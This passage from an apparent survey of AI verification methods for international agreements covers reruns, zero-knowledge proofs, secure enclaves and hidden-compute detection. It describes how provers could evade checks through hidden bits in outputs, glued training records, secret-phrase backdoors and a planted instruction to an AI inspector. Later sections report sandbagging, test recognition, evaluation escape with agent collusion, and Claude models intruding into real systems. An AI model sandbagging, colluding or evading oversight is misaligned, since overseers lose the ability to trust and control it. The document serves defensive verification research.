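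A Verifier could simply accept results that are close enough, but a dishonest Prover could exploit the tolerance. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues described how a model's operator could hide a message by choosing among acceptable outputs. Suppose one token in a hundred could be either of two without failing the check. Each such choice carries one bit, so a Prover whose data center produces a trillion tokens a day could smuggle out 1.25 gigabytes daily in ordinary-looking answers. A Prover could also run faster software than it declared and use the saved time for undeclared requests, with the small numerical changes passing as noise.

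Researchers have tried to narrow the tolerance with statistics. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues developed DiFR, a method for checking inference despite such noise. According to Cankaya, the check can already show with high statistical confidence whether a text came from the declared model. It is efficient because the Verifier runs the finished text through the model in one pass instead of regenerating it token by token. It can detect quantization (storing a model's numbers with fewer digits to save computing) and any other change that affects the results at least as strongly. A statistical analysis by Rinberg and colleagues lowered the upper limit on hidden messages by orders of magnitude compared with earlier methods, but neither this analysis nor DiFR can bring the limit to zero.

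Engineers can also remove the noise at its source, for example by writing software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, did this in 2025 and lost about 20 percent of throughput. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports minimal overhead for similar software in its V4 models. Baker and colleagues suggest converting models to whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of additions doesn't change the result.

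### Exact reruns

It may be possible to avoid even this loss of performance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that nearly all the apparent randomness in inference has causes that a Prover can record. Cankaya ran models from five families, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, on rented Nvidia chips with two widely used inference programs, both unmodified. The prompts were usually about 10,000 tokens long. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the chip type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. A100 chips rented from two different cloud companies gave identical results. A major software update changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent.

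The exception was a group of models with weights stored as small integers. For these, one piece of software added partial sums in whatever order they finished, so repeated runs differed until Cankaya switched to a different routine.

Batch size is the only relevant condition that changes from moment to moment. The Prover would need to log this one extra whole number for each pass through the model, and the Verifier could then demand an exact match. The rounding errors also become useful evidence, because they depend on the hardware and software the Prover used.

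The Verifier does not need the same chips as the Prover. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four Nvidia chip types. It predicted the results of a complete pass through the 36-layer model Qwen 3 4B, bit for bit. That model is much smaller than frontier models, and Cankaya did not optimize the program for speed. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating AI chips costs around 10,000 times as much as using them, so a Verifier might prefer the arrangement with a fast, untrusted chip and a simple, trusted device.

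The experiments also showed that batch size did not always affect the results. It made no difference when a model processed a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens, and neighboring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical numbers when the model was generating text. In these cases, an undeclared request in the batch would not change the rounding, and the Verifier would have to find it by examining the traffic or adding up the computing.

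Recomputation also works for much non-AI computing on AI chips. For a physics simulation, Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover save its state at intervals, so that the Verifier can rerun the part between two saved states. For a search through millions of possible drugs, the Verifier could repeat the analysis for a few chosen at random. The Prover could also move such work to other kinds of chips, which would make recomputing it unnecessary.

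### Training runs

Each step of training starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Repeating a frontier run in full would cost too much, so the Prover saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the Verifier picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random and repeats the training between them.

Random sampling is much weaker for training than for inference, because a single false segment can misrepresent a model's whole history, while one false answer among billions makes little difference. In an attack researchers call glueing, a Prover attaches the early record of an innocent training run to the late record of a forbidden one, so only the segment at the joint is false. If the record has 8,000 segments and the Verifier reruns 80 at random, it has a 1 percent chance of picking the false one.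 Tests that need little compute work better against this attack because the Verifier can run them on every segment. For example, it can measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints, since a joint is likely to appear as a sudden jump.

A Prover could also start from the weights it wants to explain and construct a training history that leads to them, by inventing data, choosing convenient starting weights or putting real data in a special order. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed defenses against such attacks, called proof-of-training-data. They required the starting weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random, so that the Prover could not manipulate them. They also tested whether each checkpoint had memorized the data it was supposed to have just seen, because models do unusually well on recent training examples. Baker and colleagues call these defenses powerful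 but note that experimental tests of them are limited. A Prover also cannot shuffle data in advance when the model generates its own training data as it learns, as in much reinforcement learning.

The code itself may be dishonest. A Prover could hide finished weights inside its "training data" and submit a program that copies them into place. A rerun of this program would match perfectly, although no training took place. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring that all training code have the same basic form:

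Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ), where gᵢ = ∇L(f(Xᵢ; Wᵢ))

Here Wᵢ stands for the weights at step i, Xᵢ for the data in that step, f for the model and L for the measure of its error. The gradient gᵢ shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and u is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The Verifier runs each part separately and gives it only the data it needs. The Verifier can also calculate the gradient with its own code. The rule u might be limited to 10,000 characters, far too few to contain the weights of a large model. Anyone cheating would then have to hide it in f or L, where the Verifier can concentrate its search.

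The most practical recent work on training is *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system called AFTune. It is designed for companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further on their own data. The customer never sees the weights but wants to know whether the provider did the agreed work. AFTune divides the training into a grid of blocks, each covering some of the model's layers for some of the training steps, such as four layers for three steps. During training, the provider stores and hashes only the numbers at the edges of each block, which are enough to recalculate everything inside.

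Afterwards the customer chooses blocks at random. The provider reruns them in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that runs an agreed program and signs the result, and the customer receives only the verdict. Only the block being rerun has to fit in the protected memory, so AFTune can handle large models that earlier systems of this kind could not. Jin and colleagues tested AFTune on open models of several families and sizes, and report that it slows training only slightly and that the audits are practical.

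Two rival states could adopt AFTune's division into blocks, but they would need to change other parts of the system. AFTune accepts results within a rounding tolerance and assumes that nobody has broken into the protected area. A customer may be willing to make that assumption about a commercial chip, but a rival government probably would not.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the closed facility. It lets a Prover show that a public program C, given a public input x and a secret w, produces the output y, without revealing anything more about w. For inference, C would be the structure of the model, x the prompt, y the answer and w the weights. The Verifier's machines would never handle the Prover's secrets. Cankaya treats such proofs as a backup plan, to be adopted if they become practical.

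Zero-knowledge proofs currently take far more computing than the work they verify. ZKML, a system from 2024, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove one run of a model with 81 million parameters. In the same year, zkLLM proved a pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in 803 seconds on one A100 chip. Such a model ordinarily produces about 668 tokens per second, so Baker and colleagues, counting one token per proof, estimated that the proof takes about 500,000 times as much computing as ordinary use. Cankaya notes that the pass covered 2,048 tokens and treats one proof as enough for a whole request. Generating that many tokens would take about three seconds, so on that reading the proof takes about 260 times as much computing. Even at the lower figure, proving all declared computing is not feasible.

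Proving a small sample of requests would take only a small share of the Prover's computing. In Cankaya's fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If all the proofs succeeded, the Verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computing, so the same assurance would require 1,000 chips, or 0.5 percent of the fleet. That estimate assumes that a trend measured on much smaller models continues. If the computing per proof instead rose in proportion to model size, the proofs would require 5 percent of the fleet.

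The sampling calculation does not account for a difference in arithmetic. Proof systems calculate with exact whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the AI chips performed. The outputs therefore differ slightly, and the Verifier must again allow a tolerance for rounding. Standard proof systems also reveal the model's structure, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

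*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a design to overcome both problems. Before training, the Prover publishes hashes of its dataset, its starting weights and a secret description of the training procedure. During training, its chips hash selected intermediate results at every step, while network taps hash the data passing between servers. When the Verifier challenges a step, the Prover repeats it on its own chips and feeds the intermediate results into a proof program. The program confirms that these results match the earlier hashes, then checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation in the chips' own number formats. Because it checks only parts of the calculation, the proof is much smaller than one covering all of it.

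The three researchers estimate that their method would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making training exactly repeatable, which added 1.6 to 8.2 percent in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model using eight chips. They say the total is about five orders of magnitude lower than Baker and colleagues' estimate. That comparison is too favorable to their method because their percentage leaves out the cost of producing the proofs, and because Baker and colleagues estimated the cost of proving inference rather than training.

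They think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for new chips designed for verification. They also list thirteen open problems for other researchers. The central engineering problem is to define exactly how the numbers in a calculation correspond to the data on a network cable. Other gaps concern mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and reinforcement learning. Many leading models depend on both, so the first version would cover only part of how companies build them.

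### Problems still open

The most important unsolved problem that Baker and colleagues list for reruns is detecting code and data designed to pass a partial rerun. Researchers have countered known attacks using rules of thumb, but nobody has proved that a new attack would fail. Baker and colleagues suggest several further checks, such as comparing a dataset's statistics with those of ordinary text or having an AI model read the code, but each has weaknesses. For example, someone might have planted material in a public dataset years before the Prover used it.

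The paper's other two routes to subgoal 1.A also have gaps. Taps on the cables between chips would give the Verifier much more data to compare with a declaration, but nobody knows how to use it to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared program. If the chips certify their own workloads, the Verifier still needs a way to recognize what a program does when its author has tried to disguise it.

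Baker and colleagues left exact reruns off their list of hard problems because they thought engineers could control each source of variation without much new research. Cankaya's measurements support this view for inference. Exactly rerunning full-scale training looks harder. Large runs often split single layers across the chips in a server, and the chips must then add up their partial results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing Nvidia's standard software to do this in a fixed order reduces the bandwidth between the chips by 64 to 89 percent. They propose replacing it with software they have designed but not yet deployed.

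## How can declared models and data be tested without revealing them?

A rerun can confirm that a Prover trained the model it declared, but that model may still break the rules. To check whether it does (subgoal 1.B), the Verifier may need to ask the model questions, about pathogens for example, or search its training data for forbidden material.

The Prover wants to keep its weights secret, and the Verifier wants to keep its test questions secret. A Prover that knew the questions could train its model to answer only those questions safely. Questions can also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence that test material had leaked into the training of roughly half of the 31 models they examined.

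In ordinary testing, the evaluator usually risks exposing its questions by sending them to the company's servers, relying on contracts and on the company's promise to keep no logs. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that such safeguards have long kept test questions confidential. But rival states could hardly rely on a contract, and even among companies and auditors the protection is uneven. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods are particularly poor at protecting the evaluator.

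### Confidential Computing

AFTune, the system for checking training described in the previous section, runs its audits in a protected area of a processor, also called an enclave. Confidential Computing lets two parties who distrust each other use such an enclave together:

1. The Prover and the Verifier agree on a program. It might put 500 questions to the model, score the answers and print "pass" or "fail". Both sides read its code.
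2. One side starts an enclave and loads the program. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a fresh key, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it.
3. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the hashes with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. Each side compares the hashes with those of the agreed software, which it can calculate by building the software from its source code. Each side also puts a new random number in its request, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a current one.
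5. If everything matches, the Prover sends its weights and the Verifier sends its questions, both encrypted so that only this enclave can open them.
6. The program runs, and the enclave signs the result, releases it and shuts down.

A company may also want to hide the code that runs its model, which conflicts with the first step. Trask and colleagues propose letting the company black out parts of the code, as long as the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding arrays of numbers. No function on the list can send data out, so the hidden code cannot either.

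All of this depends on the chip keeping its private key secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, which a later section discusses.

### Two pilots

The first trial between two organizations used no secret models or data. In 2024, staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for such collaborations, ran an evaluation on an Nvidia H100 chip. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the institute's secret questions. Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds on a joint call. Moving the data, running the program and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that, and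 people spent the rest reaching agreement, even though nothing in the test was sensitive.

The second pilot, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, protected real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models, with questions from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers hazards including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither institute could see the weights and that Google could not see the questions or the answers.

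Google's role in this pilot was larger than a rival state could accept. Google owned the model and the cloud it ran on, and its services signed and checked the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. They add that outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hashes, and that replacing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect everything that ran, and knowingly accepted this.

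The enclave also released much more than a verdict, because AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers to grade them. A thousand 500-character answers contain about 4 million bits. This hardly matters for a model that the public can already query, but a military model's answers could themselves be secret.

Model size is another limit. The pilot used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for the weights alone, and the data passing between them would also need protection. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, lists the lack of support for multiple AI chips as one of the hardware's limits. Harack and colleagues noted the same year that most AI hardware could not encrypt its fastest connections, but that Nvidia's next chips would begin to change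 this.

### The verification cluster

The alternative is to protect the secrets physically. A verification cluster is a small set of machines that can take in large amounts of secret evidence but let out only a short, agreed answer. It doesn't need special security features in the Prover's own chips.

Baker and colleagues would have the Verifier supply, guard and operate the computers, since it fears a rigged test. The Prover, which fears theft, would control the room around them. It can block radio signals with a metal enclosure, search people for storage devices as they leave, and watch the screens. It also controls the only outgoing data connection. If the Prover knows which tests the Verifier is running, it can work out some of the expected output in advance and look for anything else the Verifier tries to send.

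Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and secure together, where neither can read what the other brings. Building it jointly gives each side more insight into the equipment but requires them to agree on every component. Dividing the work is simpler, but it leaves the Prover's secrets on machines its rival supplied, so a single unnoticed way to get data out of the room could be disastrous. Cankaya's closed facility avoids some of these problems because each side has its own machines.

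A verification cluster can be smaller than the data centers it serves because it handles only samples and tests. But Baker and colleagues count building one among the main unsolved challenges. In 2026, IFP, an American think tank, recommended that government and industry build an entire data center whose activities outsiders can verify.

### A test for prohibited biological data

Suppose an agreement forbids training AI models on 2,000 genetic sequences from dangerous viruses. The Verifier keeps the list secret because a weapons program could use it to choose what to study. The Prover keeps its training set of 10 billion documents secret because the set took years to assemble. When training began, the Prover gave the Verifier hashes of all the documents.

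Inside the cluster, a program confirms that the documents match the hashes, then searches them for any stretch of 60 genetic letters that also appears in a listed sequence. It prints "pass" if it finds none and "fail" otherwise. With two possible answers, at most one bit leaves the cluster. If both sides are already 99 percent sure that the data will pass, the answer conveys about 0.08 bits on average. Adding a third answer, "the documents do not match the hashes", would raise the maximum to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

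The program should also run for the same length of time whatever it finds. If it stopped at the first match, and could stop in any of 1,000 different minutes, the stopping time would reveal up to 10 more bits about where the match was.

One bit per test is far too little to steal a model. A trillion one-byte weights contain 8 trillion bits, which would take about 22 billion years to extract at one test a day. But a few bits can reveal a short secret. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and some secrets need only one answer. For example, the Verifier could slip a sentence from a stolen corporate document into its list of "viruses", and a "fail" would then reveal that the Prover had trained on that document.

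Harack and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which a Verifier submits crafted data about a rival's power grid. They call for meta-evaluations, which show that a secret test does what its owner claims and nothing else. For the list of genetic sequences, a meta-evaluation could confirm that every entry comes from a known virus. The two sides could also appoint a third party they both trust to read the list, if they can find one.

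The Prover can also abuse repeated tests to find a sequence on the secret list. It could start with a million candidate sequences and submit an artificial dataset containing half of them, then one containing half of the remaining candidates, and so on. It would find a listed sequence after about 20 tests. The agreement could prevent this by accepting only datasets that the Prover hashed during real training runs, and by limiting the number of tests.

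Outsiders have already examined private training data where the parties were cooperating. *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, by the nonprofit OpenMined, describes a demonstration in which the research group EleutherAI hosted an unpublished training set and outsiders could run their own tests on it without seeing the data. Between rival states, an exact search for genetic sequences would be easy to evade, because the Prover could replace each genetic letter with an ordinary word before training and let the model learn the code. Baker and colleagues suggest that rules on how Provers format their data could help, but acknowledge that writing a fixed test requires a great deal of foresight.

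### AI inspectors

A human inspector could follow up on suspicious data in ways a fixed program cannot. But inspectors remember what they read, so every intermediate result they see could leak. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer inspectors, which would limit leaks but be very hard on the volunteers.

An AI inspector could read the data inside the cluster, design new tests as it went and answer one agreed question, such as "Does this dataset contain disguised genetic sequences?" The operators would then erase the inspector's memory. The parties would have to agree beforehand on the inspector model, its instructions and the permitted answers. Scher and Thiergart think an AI system both sides trusted could verify complicated properties without revealing anything else, but only if AI technology develops favorably.

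Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to serve as treaty inspectors. Capability is less of an obstacle now. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. That success rate is still far too low for an inspector.

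Ensuring that the inspector can be trusted is harder. Whoever trained it might have taught it to overlook certain violations, or the Prover might plant a document in its dataset that instructs any AI reader to answer "no". Each side could bring its own inspector, which would raise the output to two bits, and a disagreement would call for a closer look. If the sides share one inspector, the exact reruns described in the previous section would let each side confirm that the answer came from the agreed model, but not that the answer was right.

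### Tying the tested model to the deployed one

Even a perfectly secure test is useless if the Prover submits a different model from the one it trained or deployed. Scher and Thiergart call this the problem of authenticity, and propose confirming that the code and weights in the enclave are the same as those used in training or deployment.

Suppose the Prover declares a hash of its finished weights in April. In May the enclave confirms that the weights it receives match the hash, then runs the test. From June onward, random reruns of users' requests, as described in the previous section, use weights with the same hash. The comparison also has to cover the code, which could contain a hidden switch that makes the model behave well only in the enclave.

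Any change to the weights gives a new hash, even a small update that makes the model more polite, so an agreement has to specify which changes require a new test. Frequent testing is also risky, because a Prover could submit variants until one passes by luck. Trask and colleagues mention a commercial parallel in which a leading AI company tried 27 private variants on a public ranking and published the best score. The Verifier should therefore count failures as well as passes, because if each unsafe variant has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of 27 will pass.

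Harack and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which the training hardware encrypts the finished weights with two keys, one from each side. Nobody can read the weights until they reach the neutral data center. If the model passes, the Verifier hands over its key and the Prover can start using the model. This guarantees that the test comes before deployment and gives the Prover a strong reason to resolve any inconsistencies. It also lets the Verifier delay a rival's most expensive project, a power many states would refuse to grant.

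### When the tests themselves are weak

Secure channels and matching hashes can establish that the right model took the right test, but they can't ensure that the test is a good one. If a model explains how to make a dangerous virus more contagious, the Verifier knows that it has this ability, but if it fails to explain, it may lack the ability, the questions may have been poorly designed, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of evaluation.

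Models in late 2026 often recognize when they are being tested. Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of test questions and always behaves well on those, but gives forbidden help on 5 percent of the rest. The test will measure a rate of 1 percent. If the agreement allows 2 percent, the model passes, although users whose requests don't look like tests will get forbidden help 5 percent of the time. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, because the model still sees them during the test.

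Recent incidents show that models can respond strongly to the test itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) examined the OpenAI agents that escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation in July. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Models can also mistake reality for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

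A Prover could deliberately hide a dangerous skill by training its model to show it only when a request contains a secret phrase, which the Verifier's questions would never contain. The Verifier is more likely to find the skill with access to the weights than with only a public chatbot, because it can examine the model's internal activity during a test or train a copy further to see whether the skill emerges. It could do both inside a verification cluster, so the weights would not have to leave it. It could also search the declared training data for the secret phrase, but none of these methods is sure to work.

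MIRI wrote in March 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Baker and colleagues treat the quality of tests as a separate research problem, because even perfect tests would be useless if nobody could run them confidentially or if the Prover had hidden the model that needed testing. In the meantime, a Verifier can check facts that do not depend on how a model behaves when tested, such as how much compute went into its training, whether a dataset contains listed material and whether the agreed tests took place before release.

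Baker and colleagues suggest setting cautious thresholds where tests are imprecise and revising them as knowledge improves. MIRI adds that an agreement to slow AI development might give evaluators time to catch up.

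## How can a Verifier rule out hidden computing in a known data center?

The tests in the previous section apply only to models and data that a Prover has declared. A Prover could run a forbidden job on chips the Verifier knows about and leave it out of the declaration. For example, it might train a model on chips it reported as idle, or run extra work between users' requests. To meet subgoal 2.A, the Verifier has to show that no large hidden job ran. Such a job has to move data, draw power, and occupy chips and memory, so the Verifier can look for it in several places.

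Most signs of hidden computing are inside the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the chips in a training run exchange their distinctive traffic over the internal network, where outsiders cannot see it. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which alone does not distinguish it from other large users of electricity. The Verifier therefore needs devices on site.

### Fingerprinting the traffic in and out

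Hidden computing is of little use to a Prover that cannot get the results out. Cankaya and colleagues designed a network tap that would hash a data center's outside traffic as part of a larger gateway. The gateway would sit between the point where the data center removes the encryption that protects internet traffic and the internal network that passes requests to the servers. Every outside link would have to run through this gateway or another like it. If the Prover also encrypts traffic inside the building, the gateway would hash the encrypted traffic, and the Prover would keep the keys so that a verification cluster could decrypt samples later.

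Hashing the content of packets leaves their headers unchecked. Headers contain addresses and technical details, and the sender can choose some of these fields freely, so it could use them to hide a message that rerunning the model would not expose. The gateway overwrites these fields with zeros if they serve no purpose and with random numbers otherwise. Anyone who controlled the random numbers could also use them to signal, so the two sides produce them together. Each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random. The two sides prepare these numbers in bulk so that no packet has to wait for one.

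The timing of packets can also carry a message, as can the order in which packets from different connections leave. The gateway therefore holds packets for a few hundredths of a second and releases them on a fixed schedule. Cankaya and colleagues would also fix the order in which connections send packets and the number each may send at a time.

The gateway then hashes the content in groups of packets. Larger groups leave the Verifier fewer hashes to store, but each check requires recomputing more work. One hash per packet would mean storing an enormous number of hashes, with each check covering only a word or two, while one hash per month would mean recomputing a month of work for a single check. Very small groups could also let the Verifier work out what the Prover's model wrote. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the Verifier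 could hash every possibility and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

The storage is affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. Suppose 100,000 chips each generate 2,000 tokens a second, and the data center sends every token separately in a 200-byte wrapper. The outgoing traffic is then 40 gigabytes a second, or 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. Hard drives for that much data would have cost about €22.5 million in early 2026, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. More efficient packaging would reduce the amount of data by orders of magnitude. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, but their design still needs testing in hardware.

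The largest remaining leak is information that a Prover hides in a model's answers, as described earlier. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a Prover could still hide about 0.1 bits per token from the best statistical checks. Across 200,000 busy chips, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a terabyte, roughly the size of a large model, in less than three days. Exact reruns would close this channel. The Prover could then still send information by faking hardware failures, but only about 1,000 bits a day, which is far too little for a model but enough for a short answer.

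The gateway makes it hard to remove a hidden model from the building, but it can't rule out that someone trained one there. It also doesn't limit what a Prover can hide in incoming requests. Guards and inspections are still needed to stop data from leaving by another route, such as a radio transmitter or a drive in someone's pocket.

The "digital perimeters" that Harack and colleagues proposed in 2025 work on the same principle. Devices commit the Prover to all traffic crossing a boundary around a cluster. The boundary could enclose a building or a much smaller group of machines. A small perimeter needs more devices, but it also records data moving between parts of the same data center, including data from hidden jobs whose results never leave it.

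### Limiting the traffic between chips

Cankaya and colleagues see taps on the cables between servers as an additional defense behind the gateway, but nobody yet knows how to check a declaration against the data the taps would capture. Scher and Thiergart avoid this problem by limiting the amount of traffic, regardless of its content.

Their proposal relies on training requiring far more communication between groups of chips than inference does. In a common form of large-scale training, each group, or pod, holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After every step, the pods exchange their gradients, one number for each weight. Meta trained most of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, on pods of 128 H100s, and each step took about 6.2 seconds. At two bytes per gradient, each pod had to send and receive about 810 gigabytes per step, or 131 gigabytes a second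 in each direction. For inference, the same pod needs to send and receive only text. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it could read about 40,000 tokens a second, which at 17 bits per token comes to 85 kilobytes a second, so the training traffic is about 1.5 million times as large.

A cap between those two figures would permit inference but severely hamper training. The gap is narrower in practice, because pods can train for many steps before they exchange results, and they can compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart assume that each technique cuts communication by a factor of 100, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 megabytes a second. They suggest a cap of 125 kilobytes a second, which would make such a run about 100 times slower. They also consider a developer that gives each pod different layers of one very large model. Under the cap, this setup could process 12.5 tokens a second,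 or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, while Meta's training run processed 2.6 million a second.

Inspectors could check the bandwidth cap by examining the network equipment and installing cameras, without seeing any code. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought states could have the cap working in less than two years. It would need a supervised exception for loading models, because Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load onto a pod at 125 kilobytes a second. Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the connection briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours.

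The suggested cap is already too low for fast inference. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second, so a pod of 128 chips would produce 544 kilobytes per second, more than four times the cap. Compression could solve this for text, which Scher and Thiergart think probably needs less than one bit per token, but images and video would remain a problem. Better distributed training methods could also require a lower cap over time. And if developers come to use most of their training compute to generate data with existing models, that work would look like inference and stay under the cap.

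A well-chosen bandwidth cap can support a ban on large training runs in a particular building, but it can't stop a pod from serving a forbidden model, because that takes no more bandwidth than serving a permitted one.

### Telling training from inference by power draw

Power draw can show what kind of work chips are doing. During training, chips calculate together and then exchange results, and their power draw falls by about 30 percent during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such cycle because requests arrive and finish at irregular times. The power draw of a single chip shows finer differences. Reading a prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while writing an answer mostly means waiting for memory. Power also dips briefly at the end of each training step, when the chip updates the weights.

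Researchers published four experimental studies of this idea in or shortly before the second half of 2026. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia's chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and built a classifier that separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Over five rounds, they alternately disguised training and improved the classifier, trying 20 families of disguise. When they left one family at a time out of the classifier's training data and tested on it, accuracy averaged 92.2 percent. For the hardest disguises, whose designers could study an earlier version of the classifier, accuracy ranged from 43 to 87 percent. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that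 used several chips, which is encouraging because a large run needs thousands.

False alarms are a bigger problem at scale. The classifier mistook other work for training about 3 percent of the time. In a 100,000-chip data center that only serves users, about 3,000 chips would appear to be training at any moment. The Verifier could make the classifier less sensitive, but would then miss more hidden training. The Prover also controls the chips and software that produce the readings, so it could substitute fake readings unless special hardware prevents this.

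The Verifier can avoid that problem by using its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

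Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested the classifier on each disguise after preparing it with only the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth, which mixes small updates to a model with a lot of ordinary inference. Adding a rule that detects the dip during weight updates raised this to at least 98 percent, but the rule is less well tested against unfamiliar disguises because they added it to catch that one. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a Prover would need more chips or more time, and either would give the Verifier more to find.

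A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work, and a Prover may invent a disguise that resembles none of them. Scher and Thiergart suggested that an inspector instead record the power draw of approved work and look for departures from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 GPU with 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector was fitted only to the declared work of reading prompts, writing answers and idling. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

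The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks, because the chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours. It ran declared inference for only about half an hour. No alarm occurred in that time, but the true false-alarm rate during inference could still be as high as six an hour. An alarm means only that the work differs from the recordings, and undeclared non-AI work kept the detector in alarm almost constantly. That suits subgoal 2.A, which concerns any undeclared use, but an inspector would still have to find out what the work was.

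Kimpson's most useful finding is that some calibration mistakes can disable the detector without any visible sign. When the calibration recordings left out idle time, the detector sounded an alarm during 99.97 percent of it, so the mistake was obvious. But when Kimpson used idle time to set the alarm threshold and left it out of the examples of normal work, the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms. Training during the calibration recordings had a similar effect, and about 5 percent was enough to hide one disguised form of training completely. The absence of alarms therefore doesn't prove compliance. Kimpson recommends that the Verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly run known training to see whether the detector responds. The known training has to resemble the hidden work closely, because the detector that missed the disguised training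 after 5 percent contamination still caught ordinary training.

These three studies used readings from individual chips or small groups of chips. Putting a sensor on each of 100,000 chips would be expensive, so a practical meter would more likely measure the power supply to a rack or a whole building, about ten times a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether the rhythm of training could still be detected in such a meter's readings. Because the rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, the paper used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that tracks a faint tone as its pitch changes.

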